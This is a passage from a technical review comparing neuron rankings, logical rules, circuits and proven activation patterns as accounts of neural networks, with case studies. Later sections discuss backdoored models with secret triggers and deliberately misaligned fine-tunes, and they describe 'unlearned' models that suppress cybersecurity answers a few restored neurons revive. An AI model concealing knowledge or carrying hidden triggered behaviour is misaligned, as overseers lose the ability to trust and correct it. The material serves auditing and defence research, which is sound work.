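| Group removed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| First word of a capital city | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Not southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

Removing most of the other groups had little effect, possibly because the remaining groups compensate for them.

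### How an agreement circuit forms

A circuit can change even when the list of important neurons stays much the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found an example in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which tracks how Pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model, handles subject-verb agreement over the course of training. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where it predicts "are".

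At several points in training, they ranked the neurons at the subject by RelP score and counted how many were needed to control at least half of the behaviour. They also measured which attention head contributed most to carrying the information to the verb.

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
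| Layer of the leading head | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The model's accuracy was already 99% at step 2,000 and was 95% at the end, so most of this reorganisation happened after it had learned the task. All 21 neurons on the list at step 18,000 were also on it at step 8,000, and 18 were still on it at the end, though the leading head had changed.

To find out which head a neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. They then repeated this while holding one head's input from the subject fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared had passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through the head in layer 15, and by the end mainly through the one in layer 13, a change that a ranking of the neurons would not have shown.

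Ten smaller Pythia models, trained from different random starts, mostly showed the same shrinkage. The two clearest exceptions had setbacks in training, and the number of neurons they needed rose sharply at those points. None of the ten had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for the fully trained Pythia-1b. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. The attention head carries this information to the verb's position, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

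They measured the circuit with the agreement gap, G, which is the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The average gap was 3.48. Setting the circuit to its average activations reduced it to 0.76, and giving the circuit its values from the sentence with the other subject moved it to −2.29. Changing the subject itself gives −3.48. So

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

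sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

"Sufficiency" here measures whether the circuit can switch the answer, not whether it works with everything else ablated. The same tests on the leading head and all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions under study gave 83% and 88%. The 18 neurons therefore did nearly as well as a set about 6,000 times as large.

Three of the eight neurons at the verb support the right form, and five oppose it. Removing those five widened the gap by 24.7%.

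The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency. But sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by judgement and don't present the circuit as the model's complete mechanism. A second head, for example, carries some of the information.

### Paths with one neuron per layer

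Some methods look for the most influential path through a network, which is something between a list and a circuit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, choose one MLP neuron in each layer of a transformer that classifies images. They score the chosen neurons jointly, raising their activations h₁ to h_N together from zero to their actual values:

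joint score = (h₁ + … + h_N) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h₁ + … + ∂F/∂h_N) dα

Here F is the probability of the image's correct label, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the activations rise. The search first picks the neuron in layer 1 with the highest score, then the neuron in layer 2 that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on to the last layer.

The joint score multiplies every activation by every gradient, including those of other neurons, so it isn't a share of the output. When a and b rise together in the example network, y increases by 2, but the joint score is 4. In one of the four image models, the average score was 1.01, although a probability can change by at most 1.

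Wang and colleagues removed the chosen neurons from each model, then doubled them instead. The table gives the changes in accuracy for two models. Both models have 12 layers, so each path has 12 neurons.

| Neurons chosen by | ViT-B-16, removed | ViT-B-16, doubled | MAE-B-16, removed | MAE-B-16, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | +0.07% | −0.33% | −2.80% | −1.00% |
| Influence Pattern, an earlier path method | −0.50% | +0.46% | −15.67% | +4.15% |
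| Joint score | −2.40% | +2.04% | −26.50% | +7.28% |

The joint score found more influential neurons than the other two methods. But the search uses the correct label, so doubling the neurons can't be used to classify new images more accurately. The comparison also leaves out the 12 neurons with the highest individual gradient scores, so it doesn't show that a path is better than a plain list of the same length.

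Images of the same class tended to share neurons on their paths, and similar classes had similar paths. But computing the joint score sets every neuron on the path directly, so it never tests whether one of them affects the next. A path also contains only one neuron per layer. In the example network, the path would be a then P, or b then P, although P needs both a and b.

### Links that act as AND, OR or a sum

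A link's weight doesn't show whether the receiving neuron needs all of its inputs or just one. For example, the flows from a and b to P are both 2, and they would also be 2 if P simply added inputs of that size.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort links into three types of gate. Links form an AND gate if the receiving component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes separately. To tell these apart, they search for a circuit twice, once by disrupting links in the original run and once by restoring links in a run on a second input.

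| Gate | Effect of disrupting one link | Effect of restoring one link |
|---|---|---|
| AND | large | none |
| OR | none | large |
| ADDER | large | large |

A link is therefore AND if it appears only in the first circuit, OR if it appears only in the second, and ADDER if it appears in both. In the example network, the links from a and b matter only when disrupted, and the links from c and d matter only when restored, so the method correctly identifies a and b as an AND and c and d as an OR. The links from P and Q to y form an ADDER, but they form an AND if the target is the yes/no answer.

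Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using prompts about which of two people receives an object. They removed one or two links of the same type from the same receiving component. Removing two links did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one link did little damage.

The links in an OR gate nearly always came from components that earlier research had found to do the same job, which suggests that these components are backups for one another. The links in an AND gate usually came from components with different jobs. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

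This explains why ACDC kept only one of c and d. Most searches for circuits only disrupt links, so they find at most part of each OR gate. The part they find can depend on the order of the search or on random starting values. Gradient scores computed on the original run miss OR gates entirely. When Chen and colleagues combined both searches, the circuits varied less from run to run, and removing them did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by the usual search. Faithfulness was about the same, since one link from each OR gate is enough to preserve the output.

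The labels depend on how the search is done. If one circuit is larger than the other, some ADDER links will appear only in the larger one and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues limit this by giving both circuits about the same number of links, but this assumes that the two circuits should be about the same size. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method, so they don't measure how common each gate is in the model.

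Some gates don't fit the scheme. If a neuron turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on, disrupting one link has no effect when all three are on, and restoring one has no effect when all three are off, so both tests would miss it. The types also swap if the network's two inputs trade places, because an AND that produces "yes" is an OR that produces "no". The components in these experiments were attention heads and MLP layers, so we don't yet know how well the method sorts links between single neurons.

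### Testing a stated logical model by swapping activations

In causal abstraction, researchers first write down a logical model of how the network might reach its answers, then change the network's activations and test whether its behavior matches the model. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used this approach on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The logical model needs intermediate variables, and the researchers match each variable with a part of the network. For the example network, the variables could be "a AND b", matched with P, and "c OR d", matched with Q. The test is an interchange intervention, which has three steps:

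1. Run the network on a base input, but give the matched part its value from a source input.
2. Make the same swap in the logical model.
3. Check whether the two give the same answer.

Suppose the base input turns on only a and c, and the source input turns on only a and b. The logical model's output on the base input is no. Swapping in the source's value for "a AND b" changes that value from false to true. Since "c OR d" is already true on the base input, the logical model's output becomes yes. In the network, P changes from 0 to 1 and y rises from 3 to 5, so its output is also yes.

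Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the logical model agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca and used this accuracy as a graded measure of how well a logical model describes a network. The example network and its logical model agree on every swap, so the accuracy is 100%.

The test can expose a rule that matches a network's answers for the wrong reason, such as "yes if e is on". If the base answer is no and the source answer is yes, swapping e changes the rule's answer to yes, but the network's answer stays no.

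Even so, the wrong rule would score about 70% over random pairs of inputs, because both inputs in most pairs have the same answer and the swap changes nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* avoids this problem by reporting success rates only for swaps that involve a change in the answer. On swaps where the rule predicts a change, e would score zero.

A correct logical model can also fail the test if its variables don't line up with single neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

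h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "x₁ AND x₂". Suppose we match h₁ with x₁ and h₂ with x₂. On the base input (0, 1), h₂ is 0.94, and on the source input (1, 1), h₁ is 0.60. If we run the base input but replace h₁ with its value from the source, the sum is 1.54, so the network outputs no, but the logical model outputs yes.

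The match fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ recovers x₁, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ recovers x₂. If we swap these combinations instead of the neurons, the network and the logical model always agree. The network therefore computes an AND of the values along two directions, each spread over both neurons.

Geiger and colleagues find such directions with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn the rotation that makes the swaps agree best. They tested it on a network that takes four inputs, w, x, y and z, and answers yes if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The learned directions gave 100% accuracy for a logical model that works out each equality and then compares the results.

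They also got 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another when the two differed by a single word. The logical model had one intermediate variable, for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But closer inspection showed that the matching part of the network stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, by contrast, they could not break the variables down into the separate inputs. So a perfect score shows that the swaps have the predicted effects, but the network may still store more detail than the logical model does.

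A single logical model may also fail to cover all inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several such models on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned for a Boolean logic task. A combination of them described the network more accurately than any single model.

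## What rankings, rules and circuits can each be used for

The best kind of account depends on the task. Making a model smaller requires a list of neurons to delete. A list of scores isn't enough to prove that a model never makes a certain mistake, because the proof requires a statement about combinations of neurons.

### Shrinking a model

To shrink a model, one must know which neurons can be removed together across all the inputs it will receive. A ranking is usually enough if it averages over many inputs. In the example network, someone using single ablation on only the all-on input would wrongly delete c and d along with e. When scores are averaged over all sixteen settings, only e scores zero, and it is the only neuron that can be removed without changing any answer. A rule or a circuit would also leave out e, but either takes more work to find. The result is easy to check by deleting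 the neurons and testing the remaining network, as Eswar and colleagues did.

A model that uses few neurons on each input may still need nearly all of them across its inputs. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero with little loss of performance, but they chose which ones separately on every run. In the example, an input that turns on a, b and c needs only those three neurons, and another that turns on a, b and d needs only those, so a network that has to handle both inputs needs all four.

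### Repairing or steering a model

Repairing a network requires knowing which neurons to change, what values to give them, and what else the edit will change. A ranking helps with choosing the neurons. The repairs for repetition loops in Gemma 4 started from rankings, but only trial edits showed which candidates worked.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) shows why the value a neuron is set to matters. In the language models it studies, the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but not with those for reasoning. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the models less safe, and activating them as safety training does made the models less helpful. Two behaviours can therefore have similar neuron rankings but need different activations. A rule can express this difference because its conditions specify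 whether each neuron should be on or off.

The side effects of removing neurons depend on which other tasks use them. Onami and colleagues ranked neurons on one set of questions and measured the damage from removing them on another. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B, removing up to about 100 of the top neurons did little damage, and most of the loss came between 100 and 1,000. Tests of Chinese, American and Swiss law shared relatively many neurons, and removing the neurons for one tended to lower performance on the others. Removing one task's neurons barely affected other tasks in Gemma 3 12B, unlike in the Qwen3 models. Removing random neurons raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the Chinese legal test from 25% to 46%, another sign that these tests partly measure whether an answer has the expected form.

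Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much cleaner separation between skills. They used 46 tasks in four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different problems with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They used attribution patching to rank neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top 0.1% for each task.

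These lists overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same area and by 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Han and colleagues then gave the top neurons for one task their values from the alternative problem and measured accuracy on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average within an area and by 2.5% across areas. The loss varied by area:

- Language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere.
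- Formal reasoning neurons lowered it by 32.0% within the area and 3.0% elsewhere.
- Physical reasoning neurons lowered it by 16.0% and 4.1%.
- Social reasoning neurons lowered it by 7.9% and 2.0%.

Shared vocabulary could explain some of this, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

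The difference between the two studies probably comes from the baseline. Onami and colleagues compared each activation with zero, which gives high scores to neurons needed for every task. Han and colleagues compared two versions of a problem, so a neuron that does the same thing in both scores zero. List length is a less likely cause, because Han and colleagues found the same pattern with lists from 0.05% to 5% of neurons. Ranking neurons on contrasting pairs is therefore the better choice for editing one skill. However, the small loss in social reasoning suggests that such a list may leave out other neurons that do the same job.

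Sometimes one can steer a model without an influence score. A neuron always writes the same vector, so adding that vector to the residual stream should push the model towards whatever the neuron promotes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most, an automated description of it, and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. The chosen vectors steered the models about as well as methods that require training.

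Steering a model with a single direction may not remove a fault. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, and five of the seven tests that Onami and colleagues used were multiple-choice.

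Rules and circuits can suggest repairs that an ablation ranking misses, such as turning on c or d when a and b are already on in the example. A circuit can also identify an intermediate step to change, such as the "Texas" neurons that link "Dallas" to "Austin" in Llama.

### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An influence score needs a target quantity, and someone looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know which one to choose. The behaviour may also never appear on ordinary inputs. Suppose that neuron a in the example detects a backdoor's trigger, and the bad behaviour is answering yes. On every input without the trigger, a is off, and removing a or b changes nothing. A ranking computed from those inputs would put both at the bottom.

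If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an auditor can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given faults: backdoors, emergent misalignment (training on a narrow bad habit leads to bad behaviour in general) or subliminal learning (a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output). The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they used it to build methods that find such behaviour from the weights. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model should often still apply to the fine-tuned one.

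Single neurons have also been used to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples of the problem. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* combines the two approaches in a classifier that uses the activations of safety neurons to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its response will be harmful.

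### Has the model forgotten, or is it hiding the answer?

Shone and Dunlap's clearest use of neurons is to audit unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their study by 新智元, gives the main figures. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When they had to pick a letter, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

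The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

Comparing neurons before and after unlearning gave evidence that four of the methods let the model work out the answer and then suppress it near the output. They did this by increasing the activity of a group of neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or hundreds in one case. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

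Restoring the neurons might also restore the knowledge, a problem that a second experiment avoids. In models trained with two other methods, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal activations in one common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction can't teach a model hundreds of facts, so the facts must still have been there.

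This audit required interventions, because a list of the neurons that changed most wouldn't show whether they had stored the knowledge or were now blocking it. It didn't require a full rule or a full circuit.

Auditors also have tools that don't involve neurons:

- *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the outputs of the two models and finds the words that fine-tuning made more likely.
- *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) turns differences in weights or activations into ranked lists of words, and tests this on backdoors designed to evade particular methods.
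- Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description.

Anthropic used the last of these before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. The descriptions can include false details, so the researchers check them by other means. In one test, AI agents with the description tool were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

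### Predicting the answer to a new input

Running a model is the surest way to learn its answer. Predicting the answer is useful for questions about many inputs at once, and for testing whether an explanation is right. testingthewaters suggests that we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

A ranking can't make this kind of prediction, because the example network and the version with its gates swapped have the same Shapley values but give different answers once c turns off. A rule predicts both answers correctly, as does a circuit that specifies how each neuron combines its inputs.

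In language models, there is little evidence for such predictions. Sovrano and colleagues found good rules for fewer than a quarter of the influential units, and an extra adverb weakened the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b. Descriptions of single neurons have done better at the narrower task of predicting when a neuron fires, which is only part of predicting what the model will answer. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents use such descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

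### Proving a property

A proof has to cover every input in some region, including untested ones. The usual approach is to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a small region around a known image. These regions rarely contain ordinary new images, because they must exclude any altered image that fools the network, and such an image can be closer to the original than a new one is.

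Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define the region by the network's neurons instead. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and others that must be off, and leaves the rest free. If F_i(x) is the network's score for label i, the property to prove is

F_i(x) > F_j(x) for every other label j and every input x that follows the pattern

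A logical rule can guarantee the network's output. In the example network, when a, b and c are all on, the first second-layer neuron is 1, the second is 0 regardless of d, and y is 5. Every input that follows this pattern therefore gets a yes. We can't prove this from the scores 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, because they don't capture what happens when c turns on or off.

Geng and colleagues find a label's pattern by recording which neurons are on for its training images. To match the pattern, an image must turn on every neuron that is on for at least a share δ of those training images, and leave off every neuron that is on for at most 1 − δ of them. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter. They tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With δ = 1, 9,749 images matched the pattern for their own digit, but there were 208 matches with the wrong digit's pattern. With δ = 0.99,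 the numbers were 7,815 and 24, and with δ = 0.9 they were 778 and 0.

They then used Marabou, a program that checks such statements mathematically. A single proven pattern covered up to 84% of the test images of a digit, while regions around the training images covered none. The proof establishes only what the network will answer, and that answer may be wrong. For example, one test image labelled 7 follows the proven pattern for 1, so the network is certain to classify it as a 1.

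Patterns found this way include many neurons that the proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, free one neuron at a time and leave it free if Marabou can still complete the proof. Starting from "all five on" in the example, a and b must stay on. c can be freed because d is still on, but d must then stay on, and e can be freed. The result is "a on, b on, d on". As with ACDC, the order decides whether c or d stays, but here the rule is true either way, and it covers two of the three settings that give a yes.

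Patterns with fewer neurons cover more inputs. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the regions around three known points covered 4.23% of the situations in which it should advise a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.61%. One learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons from that pattern increased its coverage to 32.43%.

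Proofs can take too much computation to be practical. According to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Verification programs skip most of these patterns, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case. For VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, Geng and colleagues could only estimate which neurons a minimal pattern needs, using images designed to fool the network. They found that these neurons corresponded to visible features, but that is much weaker evidence than a proof.

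### The accounts side by side

The table lists proven patterns separately from other rules because they differ greatly in how much computation they need and what they guarantee. The model sizes are the largest in the studies discussed so far.

| Account | What it states | Cost | Largest model | How to check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | how much each neuron affects a target | one run and one backward pass per input, or one run per neuron | 123 billion parameters | remove neurons from the top and the bottom | how neurons combine |
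| Logical rule | which combinations of neurons give an answer | low for one layer, but can explode across layers | 66 million parameters for a whole task, 7 billion for rules about single units | compare its answers with the model's, then set the neurons and see if the answer follows | the size of each effect |
| Circuit | which neurons affect which, and how strongly | about one backward pass per receiving neuron, or one run per link | 8 billion parameters for single neurons | ablate what it leaves out, or swap activations between inputs | AND and OR, unless the search tests for both |
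| Proven pattern | that every input following it gets the same answer | up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons | small image classifiers | a verification program | inputs outside the pattern, and whether the answer is right |

### Is a ranking enough?

Many tasks need only one sufficient set of neurons, and a ranking is the easiest way to find one. We can test directly whether a smaller model still works, a steered model changes its behaviour, or a detector fires on the right text, without knowing how the neurons combine. Two large interpretability teams have also shifted towards practical problems, though neither endorsed neuron rankings in particular. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes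 a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Preventing a behaviour is harder than preserving it. Keeping a, b and c is enough to preserve a yes in the example, but preventing one requires breaking every sufficient set. Removing a does this because both sets contain it, but removing c leaves {a, b, d} intact. When a dangerous behaviour has several sufficient sets with no neuron in common, no single neuron is necessary, and a ranking by single ablation may not reveal any of the neurons involved. This matters more for safety work, which is often about prevention, than for shrinking models.

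Explaining or proving what a network does requires knowing how its neurons combine, even when a ranking is accurate. For example, knowing that neurons a and b matter most doesn't explain why the network answers no when both are on and c and d are off. But a complete account of how the neurons combine may be of no practical use if it runs to thousands of rules or links. For most behaviours of a large model, the realistic alternative to a ranking is a short rule or circuit that covers a narrow set of inputs. This is still useful if those inputs are the ones that matter, as with a backdoor whose trigger is known.

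Rules and circuits also depend on rankings, because most methods first use a score to choose which neurons to consider. In the example network, NeuroLogic's first step would include e, and a circuit built from RelP scores would leave out c and d. Later steps can't add back a neuron that the first step dropped. Methods that examine every neuron or link, such as ACDC and the search for minimal patterns, avoid this problem but are too slow for the neurons of a large model. A faster precaution is to score neurons twice, by removing and by restoring them, as Chen and colleagues do for links, and to keep any neuron that scores high in either test.
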